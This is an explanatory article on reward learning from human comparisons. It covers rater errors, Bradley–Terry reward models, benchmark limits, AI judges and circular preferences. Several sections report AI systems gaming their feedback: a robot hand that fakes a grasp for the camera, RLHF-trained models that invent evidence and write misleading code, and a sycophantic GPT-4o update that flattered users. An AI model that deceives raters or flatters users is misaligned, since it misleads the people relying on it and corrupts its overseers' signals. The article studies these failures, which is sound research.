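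In a separate simulation with a program as the rater, a wrong assumption about the agent usually led to a worse policy. For an agent that never acted at random, the average return was 7.9 when the program assumed this correctly and 3.5 when it assumed that half the agent's actions were random. But an agent with 10% random actions did best when the program assumed it had none. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the agent's known limits, or showing them its latest behaviour before each round of questions. The 2017 instruction to judge only what happens in the clip is meant instead to keep raters' assumptions about the agent out of their judgements.

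### When most raters are wrong

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using judgements from evaluators who watched it through a camera. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp because evaluators couldn't tell from the picture how far apart the two were. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

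More raters would not have helped, because they would all have seen the same misleading picture. If each rater has an 80% chance of being right, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. If the picture misleads 60% of people, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time, and a larger panel is right even less often. The reward model then correctly learns that people prefer the fake grasp.

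Wen and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Wen and colleagues knew the correct answers, so they could measure how often a model was right and how often people thought it was. They trained the reading model with either a reward model based on judgements of similar arguments or one based on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded solutions that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

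The raters were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run the code. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The last two columns below cover only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
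|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely got better at the tasks, and the share of correct answers fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the raters' own tests. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests. Raters judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so the raters had not become lazy.

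A later reanalysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts serious doubt on the cause. They found that the training code had cut each passage to about 480 tokens, when the average passage had about 5,000. They estimate that this made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models were given none of the passage. When a model can't find the right answer and its reward model can't identify it either, training can teach the model little except how to persuade.

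Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy remained close to chance. However, the original pattern of rewards rising while accuracy fell did not recur, so it may also have depended on the older model.

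The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the reward models' limited information was deliberate, since human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests on people or retrain the programming model, though they found shortened problems in the programming task too. The people in the original study did approve more wrong answers, but the reading results are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, and better evidence of what happens when the source of the reward cannot check the facts.

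*Machine Bullshit* (2025) adds to this concern. It found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements.

### Sycophancy

A language model is sycophantic if it endorses what the user believes even when the belief is false. Raters encourage this if they prefer agreement to correction, and the preference need not be strong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training can enlarge it. In a standard idealisation of policy training, each response's new probability is proportional to

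(old probability) × e^(β*r*)

where *r* is the response's reward and β is the strength of training.

Suppose raters prefer a reply that endorses a user's mistake to one that corrects it 62% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, endorsement then has a reward about 0.5 higher. If the original model endorses such mistakes 30% of the time, and all replies of the same kind have the same reward, the trained model does so

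- 54% of the time at β = 2,
- 76% at β = 4, and
- 96% at β = 8.

The raters' bias stays at 62% throughout. The result also depends on how often the model endorses the mistake before training. If it does so only 1% of the time, the rate rises to about 7% at β = 4. Shapira and colleagues make the same point more generally, that there is little to amplify if the original model already answers confidently whatever the user believes. Real rewards vary within each kind of reply, so a few endorsements with very high rewards can reverse the direction of the change under strong training.

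In their experiments, agreement often received a higher reward, and behaviour shifted in every configuration. To correct this, they subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its original level. Developers who use this penalty need a way to recognise when a user's belief is false and when a reply endorses it.

The best-known failure in a product was an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The software blogger Willison quotes the company's early assessment that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may together have caused the problem. One was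 an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A thumbs-up comes from a user rather than a hired rater, and it rates one answer instead of comparing two. The user is judging an answer about their own plans or beliefs, where flattery is most likely to sway them. Lambert relays a related question from the researcher John Schulman about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the responses. Separating the two roles might reduce the influence of flattery, but it makes long conversations hard to label.

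*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, reports that some testers noticed the model seemed slightly "off". The company released it anyway because users had responded well in trials. Those trials measured the same short-term approval that the new reward was built on, so they were unlikely to reveal the fault.

### Giving raters help

When raters go wrong because they can't see something, the natural fix is to show it to them, as the white lines did for the robot hand. Comparison also helps a little, because the alternative gives the rater an idea of what was possible. In his essay, Christiano mentions an earlier proposal that went further by having a critic who reviews each action and can suggest a better one.

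Access to the facts can make a large difference. In experiments by Chandna and colleagues, restoring the full passages raised accuracy from near chance to 72%. That increase overstates the benefit of a better-informed judge, because the model being trained also got the full passages.

Giving people tools doesn't guarantee accurate judgements either. The students in Wen's study could write and run tests, but they still approved almost half of the trained model's wrong programs. The model had been trained with a reward for passing simple tests, the kind the students tended to write. A tool helps most when it checks something the policy hasn't already learned to satisfy.

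Language models can give raters stronger help by splitting a task into smaller parts, writing test cases, criticising an answer, or debating each other in front of the rater. In 2024, Wen and colleagues pointed out that most research on these methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, and named the 2022 work on critiques by Saunders and colleagues as the exception. Wen's team also tried an automatic detector, which checks a model's internal activity for signs that its answer is wrong. The detector had been almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on Wen's programming model.

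Another idea is to delay the judgement. *RLHS* (2025) proposes hindsight simulation, which means simulating an answer's consequences before collecting feedback, so that the feedback can reflect those consequences as well as how the answer sounds. This is useful for advice that pleases people at first but disappoints them later, as long as the simulated consequences are accurate.

An AI judge can also replace the rater altogether. In *TaP*, AI judges agreed with one another more than 90% of the time and with people between just under 80% and 90.33% of the time, so they were more consistent than the human annotators. Agreement with people doesn't prove that a judge is right, though, because a judge that shared their bias towards confident answers would also agree with them often.

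Wu tested how firmly such judges hold to their choices, using fifteen models from 2025 or earlier. After each model chose between two responses, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. The models resisted in large part because they could reread their own earlier reasoning. When Wu had DeepSeek-R1 give its choice without reasons, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Openly pressing the models to change sides worked far better than calm misattribution, with the median model giving in 91.4% of the time among the thirteen with comparable results.

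## Step three: fitting a reward model to the comparisons

The reward model is trained by ordinary supervised learning, except that it has to output a number for every step of behaviour, while the raters only said which of two clips was better.

### From two clips to a probability

Christiano and colleagues got round this by adding up the predicted rewards. If *r̂*(*o*ₜ, *a*ₜ) is the reward that the model predicts for one step, the score of a clip σ is

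*R*(σ) = *r̂*(*o*₀, *a*₀) + *r̂*(*o*₁, *a*₁) + … + *r̂*(*o*ₖ₋₁, *a*ₖ₋₁)

The Bradley–Terry formula from step one then turns the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*R*(σ¹) − *R*(σ²))))

The sum has no discounting, which amounts to assuming that raters don't care whether something good happens early or late in the clip.

Elo ratings in chess use the same formula on a different scale. A player who is *D* Elo points ahead has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), so a difference of 1 in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. A chess player's rating is based on many games, but a clip may appear in only one comparison. The network must therefore predict a clip's rating from what happens in it, so it can also rate clips that nobody has compared.

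Training looks for the network weights that make the raters' actual answers as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy, summed over all the stored comparisons. For one comparison, with μ₁ and μ₂ as the two stored preference weights, this is

loss = −μ₁ log *P* − μ₂ log(1 − *P*)

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 1.2 for the left clip and 0.2 for the right. The difference is 1, so *P* = 0.731. The loss then depends on the rater's answer:

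| Rater's answer | Loss | Slope with respect to the left clip's score |
|---|---|---|
| Left is better | 0.313 | −0.269 |
| Tie | 0.813 | 0.231 |
| Right is better | 1.313 | 0.731 |

The slope for the left clip's score is *P* − μ₁, and the slope for the right clip's score is its negative. Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its slope. If the rater picks the left clip, the left score rises and the right score falls, but only slightly, because the model already gave this answer the higher probability. If the rater picks the right clip, the scores move the other way, nearly three times as strongly. If the rater calls a tie, the scores move closer together.

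Because a clip's score is a plain sum, training pushes the predicted reward for every step in the clip equally. Suppose a winning clip has 24 steps of flying straight and one in which an enemy ship explodes. Training pushes up all 25 predicted rewards equally, although only the explosion mattered. Over many comparisons, flying straight appears about as often in losing clips as in winning ones, so the upward and downward pushes on its reward roughly cancel. Explosions appear mostly in winning clips, so the upward pushes on their reward accumulate. The network can therefore learn which steps matter from answers about whole clips, provided the clips are varied enough. If two events always happen together, it can't learn from the comparisons which one matters.

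### What the 2017 team added to the basic fit

The robot reward model was a small network with two layers of 64 units. The Atari model took images as input, so it passed the last four screens through four convolutional layers before producing a single number. Networks like these can easily memorise 700 answers, the number collected for each robot task. Christiano and colleagues made several additions to the fitting procedure, partly to prevent this.

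One addition was the ensemble of three reward models from step one. Each model was fitted to its own resample of the stored comparisons, drawn with replacement and equal in size to the full store. The models make somewhat different errors, so averaging their outputs should cancel some of those errors.

For each model, the researchers held out a fraction 1/*e* of the data, about 37%, to check its predictions on answers it had not been trained on. With 700 comparisons, that is about 257. A resample of this kind, with *n* draws with replacement from *n* comparisons, misses the same share on average, because the chance of never drawing a given comparison is (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches 1/*e* as *n* grows.

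The researchers regularised the model by adding a penalty for large network weights to the loss, and they adjusted the penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio suggests that the model is memorising the training data, so the penalty should be increased, while a ratio close to 1 suggests that the penalty is stopping the model from learning all it could. For Atari, they also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

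The team normalised each model's output before averaging, so that a model with larger numbers would not dominate. The final reward had a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but it changes how strongly the reinforcement-learning algorithm reacts. A fixed scale let the team keep algorithm settings that already worked with ordinary rewards.

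Finally, they assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the difference between two clips grows, but a person can press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. The probability that the rater prefers the first clip becomes

*P*′ = 0.9 *P* + 0.05

and it never goes below 5% or above 95%. The effect is largest when an answer flatly contradicts a confident prediction. In the table below, the pull is the size of the slope.

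| Score difference | Loss for a contrary answer, plain | Loss with 10% random answers | Pull, plain | Pull with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 | below 0.001 |

When the predicted rewards differ by 5, the gradient from one accidental wrong answer is about nine times as large in the plain model as in the model that allows for rater error. The drawback is that allowing for error treats any answer that strongly contradicts the model's prediction as a likely mistake, so a reward model that is confidently wrong learns more slowly from raters who are right.

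The researchers wrote that early experiments had found these additions helpful. They later removed two of them in separate tests, using a program in place of the raters. One test trained a single reward model instead of three, and the other dropped the penalty on large weights and kept only dropout. They plotted the learning curves, each averaged over three to five runs, but didn't discuss either result. The single-model test also changed how the system chose its questions, because a single model has no disagreement to measure and the questions had to be picked at random. These tests are therefore weak evidence for copying either addition.

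### What comparisons leave undetermined

Some changes to a reward function make no difference to any comparison, so no amount of comparison data can rule them out. The simplest is adding a constant to the reward for every step. Adding 0.1, for example, raises the score of every 25-step clip by 2.5 but leaves the differences between scores, the probabilities and the losses unchanged.

An arbitrary constant in the reward is harmless if every run lasts equally long, because it adds the same amount to every policy's total. If a run can end early, a positive constant favours policies that keep it going, and a negative one favours policies that end it quickly. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem incidentally, by removing early endings from their tasks so that an ending couldn't give the agent a hint about the goal.

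Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what else comparisons leave open. They assumed unlimited data and raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If raters compare whole trajectories, the main freedom left is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with the same number for all starting states, and change the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ to

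*r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

In the discounted sum along a trajectory, the Φ of each state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two cancel. This leaves only the Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every trajectory.

In a maze, Φ could be higher for states closer to the exit. With γ near 1, the new reward is positive for each step towards the exit and negative for each step away, while the original gives a reward only at the exit. The two reward functions look different, but the same policy is best under both. This kind of ambiguity doesn't matter if the only aim is to find the best policy.

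The rewards for situations that never arise in training also stay undetermined. They matter when the reward model is used in a new environment where those situations arise. Skalse and colleagues point out that the reward in those situations depends mostly on how the learning algorithm happens to generalise.

In theory, comparing fragments of trajectories can determine the reward of every possible transition, including the zero point, but only if raters can compare fragments of any length, such as a single step against an empty fragment. Clips of one fixed length, like those used in 2017, don't determine the zero point.

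Raters who sometimes make mistakes can reveal more about their values than raters who never do. Suppose one rater values three trajectories at 3, 1 and 0, and another values them at 3, 2 and 0. If neither made mistakes, their comparisons would be identical, because they rank the trajectories in the same order. But if a policy has to choose between the middle trajectory and an even chance of the best or the worst, which is worth 1.5 on average, the first rater would want the gamble and the second would not. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first rater picks the middle trajectory over the worst 73% of the time and the second 88% of the time, so we can estimate how large the differences in value are from how often the raters make mistakes.

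The result depends on mistakes following the assumed curve, and Whitfill and Slocum's example of the spelling mistake and the drug dose shows that they may not. Other patterns of answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, don't fit any single score.

### Scoring a whole response

With language models, the reward model is usually a language model itself. Developers take a network that has already learned to write, remove the last layer, which produces a probability for each possible next token, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. That layer is the scalar head. It starts with random weights, while the rest of the network starts with everything it learned about language. The network reads the prompt *x* and the complete response *y* and gives a score *r*(*x*, *y*). If *y*₊ is the response the rater preferred and *y*₋ the other, the loss is

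−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₊) − *r*(*x*, *y*₋))

This is the 2017 loss with one score for the whole response instead of a sum over steps. The comparisons still don't determine the zero point of the scores, which can differ from prompt to prompt. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt but not for another changes no comparison. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) set an overall zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in its dataset averaged 0.

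OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable. To get more comparisons from each prompt, the developers had labellers rank between four and nine responses at once. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

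Those pairs overlap heavily. When the developers shuffled them all into one dataset, the model overfitted in a single pass, because the same response could appear in eight separate updates. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which also let them compute each response's score only once.

### How often reward models are right

The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. To test whether InstructGPT's reward model had learned only the preferences of the labellers it was trained on, the developers split their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on comparisons from the held-out labellers, against 72.4% for labellers in the training groups. Most of what the model learned therefore carried over to other people,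 at least among labellers hired and instructed for the same project.

The labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have. A reward model could do better than this. Under the simple model of rater error from step two, one that always picked the better response would match a labeller about 84% of the time.

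More data and larger networks both improve the reward model's accuracy, but slowly. In the summarisation experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 would add only about 3.3 points.

A single accuracy figure can also hide a consistent bias. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labellers improved summaries with small edits. The largest reward model tested on these edits scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of the time that a separate group of people preferred it. But when the edit made the summary shorter, these figures fell to 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people. A policy trained on this model would have some incentive to write longer summaries than people want.

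Benchmarks test reward models on problems chosen to expose such faults. RewardBench (2024) uses pairs of responses covering chat, safety and reasoning. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes several later benchmarks, including RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model detects subtle changes in content and is unaffected by changes in style, and RMB, which covers 49 real-world scenarios.

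*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. In most of its 1,865 problems, the reward model has to score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts came from previously unpublished real conversations. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original. The last column shows the results for Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that was the best at the time.

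| Domain | What the reward model has to do | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Reject responses with subtle errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | Notice whether a response obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | Pick the correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | Tell when to refuse and when to help | 96.7 |
| Focus | Reject responses that drift off the question | 98.4 |
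| Ties | Score all correct answers above all wrong ones, without strong preferences among the correct ones | 81.2 |

The ties domain uses questions like "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model that scored "green" far above "red" would push a policy to answer "green" every time, even though "red" is also correct.

### Whether accuracy predicts a good policy

A developer wants a reward model that produces a good policy, and benchmark scores only partly help to find one. Malik and colleagues tested two uses of reward models. In the first, best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. They tested 113 reward models with 16 responses per prompt, and the average quality of a reward model's picks had a correlation of 0.87 with its benchmark score.

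In the second experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine standard tests. Very weak reward models gave worse results. Those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that were about equally good, scoring close to the 60.3 of a model trained on the same preferences by direct preference optimisation.

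Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than that. They were built from a different language model than the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished network.

Best-of-N demands less of the reward model than reinforcement learning does, because it samples responses from a fixed policy. Reinforcement learning keeps moving the policy towards whatever scores well, including kinds of response that were in neither the benchmark nor the training data.

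Other studies find an even weaker link. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a higher RewardBench score did not reliably lead to a better policy, although a larger reward model helped. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers, while one trained with a 72-billion-parameter model kept its answer lengths much more stable and got better results.

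Benchmarks closer to the intended use seem to predict policy quality better. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. A general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' quality, while a culture-specific one explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also claims a much closer match than other benchmarks, for reward models that have to follow an individual user's tastes. People who build a benchmark have an interest in showing that it predicts well, so this result would be more convincing from someone else.

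Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer one explanation for the weak link, which is that accuracy counts all errors as equally bad. In a simplified form of policy training, the push on a response is its probability multiplied by the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. Suppose a policy gives the best response, worth 1, with a probability of 1%, and a mediocre one, worth 0.8, with a probability of 20%. Everything else it writes is worth −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the pushes are

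- mediocre response: 0.20 × (0.8 + 0.62) = 0.284
- best response: 0.01 × (1 + 0.62) = 0.016

The mediocre response gets a push more than 17 times as strong and soon crowds out the best one, after which training can stall for a very long time. If the reward model instead wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, the average falls to −0.98, the mediocre response is pushed down slightly, and the policy moves towards the best response. The error makes the reward model less accurate but improves the training. Errors usually do no harm when they concern responses that the policy almost never writes, or that score below its average anyway.

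The researchers then trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. They compared ordinary accuracy with a version that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when all the inferior responses score below the policy's average. The second measure usually predicted the policy's improvement better, but its correlation stayed below 0.4, and in some settings the correlations were negative. The researchers used another reward model to measure "true" quality, so people might rank the policies differently.

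Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything a policy writes, training is slow even when the ranking is perfect. For these reasons, developers can use a benchmark to discard poor reward models, but to choose among the good ones they have to train a policy with each and compare the results.

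### Reward models that write out their reasoning

A scalar head outputs a score without reasons. Since about 2024, developers have also trained generative reward models, which are AI judges that write an assessment of two responses and end with a verdict. Training usually rewards the judge for matching the human label. Developers can check the written assessment, which also improves the judgement.

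Language models that judge comparisons often pick the right response for bad reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split human experts' explanations into separate points and measured how many of those points each of 19 language models found. In one case, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the same response as the expert. o3 counted the characters and noted that the other response never named the product. o3-mini cited the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters", and found none of the expert's four points. Across the whole test, the two models were about equally accurate, but o3-mini found only about half as many of the experts' points as o3. Even the best models found only around 40% of the points.

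*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found the same mismatch between verdict and reasons in comparisons, but hardly ever in mathematics. Bad reasoning is very unlikely to reach the right answer to a mathematical problem, because there are so many wrong ones. A comparison has only two possible answers, so random guessing is right half the time.

A judge of this kind may do well on a benchmark and still be a poor source of reward. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. They used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests.

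The table gives the share of correct verdicts for which each judge's reasons missed the point.

| Benchmark | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 62.4% | 36.9% |

A judge that picks the kinder response because it has bullet points will be right as long as kindness and bullet points go together. But a policy in training can produce one without the other, and will learn to produce the bullet points. This is a plausible explanation for the collapse, but the two judges come from different developers and differ in many ways, so comparing them can't establish the cause. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and decided whether a judge's reasons matched them, so the exact percentages also depend on that model.

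Both groups responded by rewarding a judge only when both its verdict and its reasons were right. Lai and colleagues found that training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its share of bad reasons on HelpSteer3 from 40.0% to 46.9%, whereas their method lowered it to 29.2%. Wang and colleagues reported that their method beat verdict-only training by 3 points on RM-Bench and 7 points on JudgeBench. In both studies, judges trained this way also produced better policies.

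However, judges that reason before giving a verdict can produce worse policies. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges of creative writing that reason first with ones that answer immediately, in five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The standard of quality was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes for human-written stories. The reasoning judges agreed with it more often at every size, but training with the judges that answered immediately gave the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. At their best, those policies were ahead by 126 Elo points on average, enough to win about two-thirds of direct comparisons.

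The same happened within a single training run. A reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. One possible reason is that the judge was trained only on whether its verdicts were correct, so its reasoning may have suited the human-written stories it learned from but become unreliable on the policy's stories.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, with supervised learning for immediate answers and reinforcement learning for reasoning. The reference judge also answered immediately and came from the same model family, which could have favoured judges like it. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different, larger model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the policy trained without reasoning 42 times, which is no better than chance. A highly rated policy could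 also produce repetitive writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the higher-rated policy began with the same line.

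## When no single score fits people's preferences

A reward model gives each response or clip one number. Fitting those numbers to comparisons assumes that people's preferences form one consistent ordering, that raters want the same things and differ only through random mistakes, and that they judge a clip by adding up the rewards in it. Any of these assumptions can fail, and the reward model may then rank the wrong option first no matter how much data it has.

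### Preferences that go round in a circle

Suppose 100 people compare three answers to the same question. Each person has a consistent ranking and never makes a mistake:

- 40 people rank them A, B, C
- 35 people rank them B, C, A
- 25 people rank them C, A, B

Then 65 people prefer A to B, 75 prefer B to C, and 60 prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If raters see every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.07 for B, 0 for A and −0.27 for C.

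| Comparison | People who prefer the first answer | Prediction from the best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 65% | 48% |
| B or C | 75% | 58% |
| C or A | 60% | 43% |

Every prediction is about 17 points too low. A policy trained only to maximise the score would always answer B, although 65% of people prefer A to B. The scores also depend on which pairs raters see. If most of the comparisons were between A and B, A would get the highest score.

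Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) note in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers have long debated whether individual people have circular preferences. The example doesn't depend on the answer, because each person in it has consistent preferences and only the group's preferences are circular.

A model that takes both answers as input and predicts which one people prefer can represent circular preferences. But it doesn't give the policy a score to maximize, so the policy needs a different goal.

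### Treating comparisons as a game

In *Optimizing with comparisons*, Christiano proposes treating the comparisons as a zero-sum game. Two players each choose an answer without seeing the other's choice, and the player whose answer the rater prefers wins a point from the other. If preferences did follow a single score, the best strategy would be to play the highest-scoring answer, so the game includes ordinary reward maximisation as a special case.

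When preferences are circular, any fixed answer loses to some other answer, so a player does better by mixing them. The goal is the minimax equilibrium, the mix with the best worst-case result. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the probabilities of playing A, B and C. A beats B by 15 points more than an even split, B beats C by 25, and C beats A by 10. If one answer did better than the others against the mix, a player could gain by using it more often, so at equilibrium all three must break even:

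- A: 15*b* − 10*c* = 0
- B: 25*c* − 15*a* = 0
- C: 10*a* − 25*b* = 0

The probabilities add up to 1, which gives *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.3. No opponent can beat this mix more than half the time. The policy now gives B, the answer with the highest Bradley–Terry score, least often.

Christiano thought this equilibrium would be fine for most of the uses he had in mind, because it contains only answers that no alternative reliably improves on. For example, replacing B with A would please 65% of people, but A does much worse than B against C. He called the equilibrium the "only possibly-sensible solution" for circular preferences, but admitted it might still not be sensible. One drawback is that two users who ask the same question may get different answers purely by chance.

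Munos and colleagues turned the idea into a way to train language models. Their policy's reward for a response is the probability that people prefer it to an opponent's response, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Choosing the opponent is difficult because a policy that trains against its own latest version can cycle from B to A, from A to C, and from C back to B.

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids this by training against a blend of the current policy π and the reference policy:

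π′(*y*) ∝ π(*y*)^(1−ητ) × π_ref(*y*)^(ητ)

The next policy gives response *y* a probability proportional to

π′(*y*) × e^(η*P*(*y* beats π′))

Here η is the step size and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. For a policy stored as a table of probabilities, the researchers proved that, with suitable step sizes, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(*T* + 1)) after *T* steps, so the latest policy itself approaches the equilibrium. Some older methods guarantee this only for an average of all past policies, which would mean storing many copies of a large language model.

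The researchers trained a policy against several opponents on a summarisation task and had another language model, PaLM 2 Large, compare its summaries with those from ordinary RLHF. The policy won 59.8% of comparisons after training against a blend of itself and the reference policy, with a weight of 0.125 on the reference policy. It won 48.9% after training against itself alone and 14.8% after training against the reference policy alone. The researchers said they weren't trying to show that their method was better than RLHF. The two approaches used different learned models of preference, which may not have been equally good, and no person judged the summaries.

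Later work has extended the method. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies it to image generators, with a penalty that keeps each new policy close to the last one. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) samples several responses to a prompt and solves the game among them instead of training a policy.

### Combining people who want different things

Disagreement can cause trouble even with only two options. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Should it mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students? Most of its users come from better-off families and would slightly prefer to read about something else. Here is the example with invented values:

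| Answer | Value to the better-off 80% | Value to the low-income 20% | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 4 | 10 | 5.2 |
| Leaves it out | 5 | 0 | 4.0 |

If all the students choose the answer they value more, 80% choose the one that leaves out the grant. The reward model then scores that answer about 1.4 higher, and the policy learns not to mention the grant.

The grant answer does a little better if each student's choices follow the Bradley–Terry curve. Better-off students then choose it 27% of the time, because the difference between the answers matters little to them, but the other answer still wins 58.5% of all comparisons. Low-income students already choose the grant answer almost every time, so raising its value to them from 10 to 1,000 would barely change the result.

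Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's income or the instructions the rater was following. They proved that if raters see all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank options by their Borda count, which is how often each would win against another option chosen at random. In the circular example, A's count is (65 + 40)/2 = 52.5%, B's is 55% and C's is 42.5%, so B comes first.

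The Borda count has well-known weaknesses as a voting rule. A would have beaten B by 65 to 35 if nobody had proposed C, but including C makes B the winner, even though C comes last. People can also gain by lying. The 25 people who rank the answers C, A, B see their least favourite win. If they pretend to prefer A to C, A's count rises to 65% and their second choice wins instead.

Changing the voting rule wouldn't remove every problem. Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences* that social choice theorists have proved that no method of combining preferences can meet every fairness condition at once. Giving more weight to strong preferences could also let a few people with extreme views decide the outcome.

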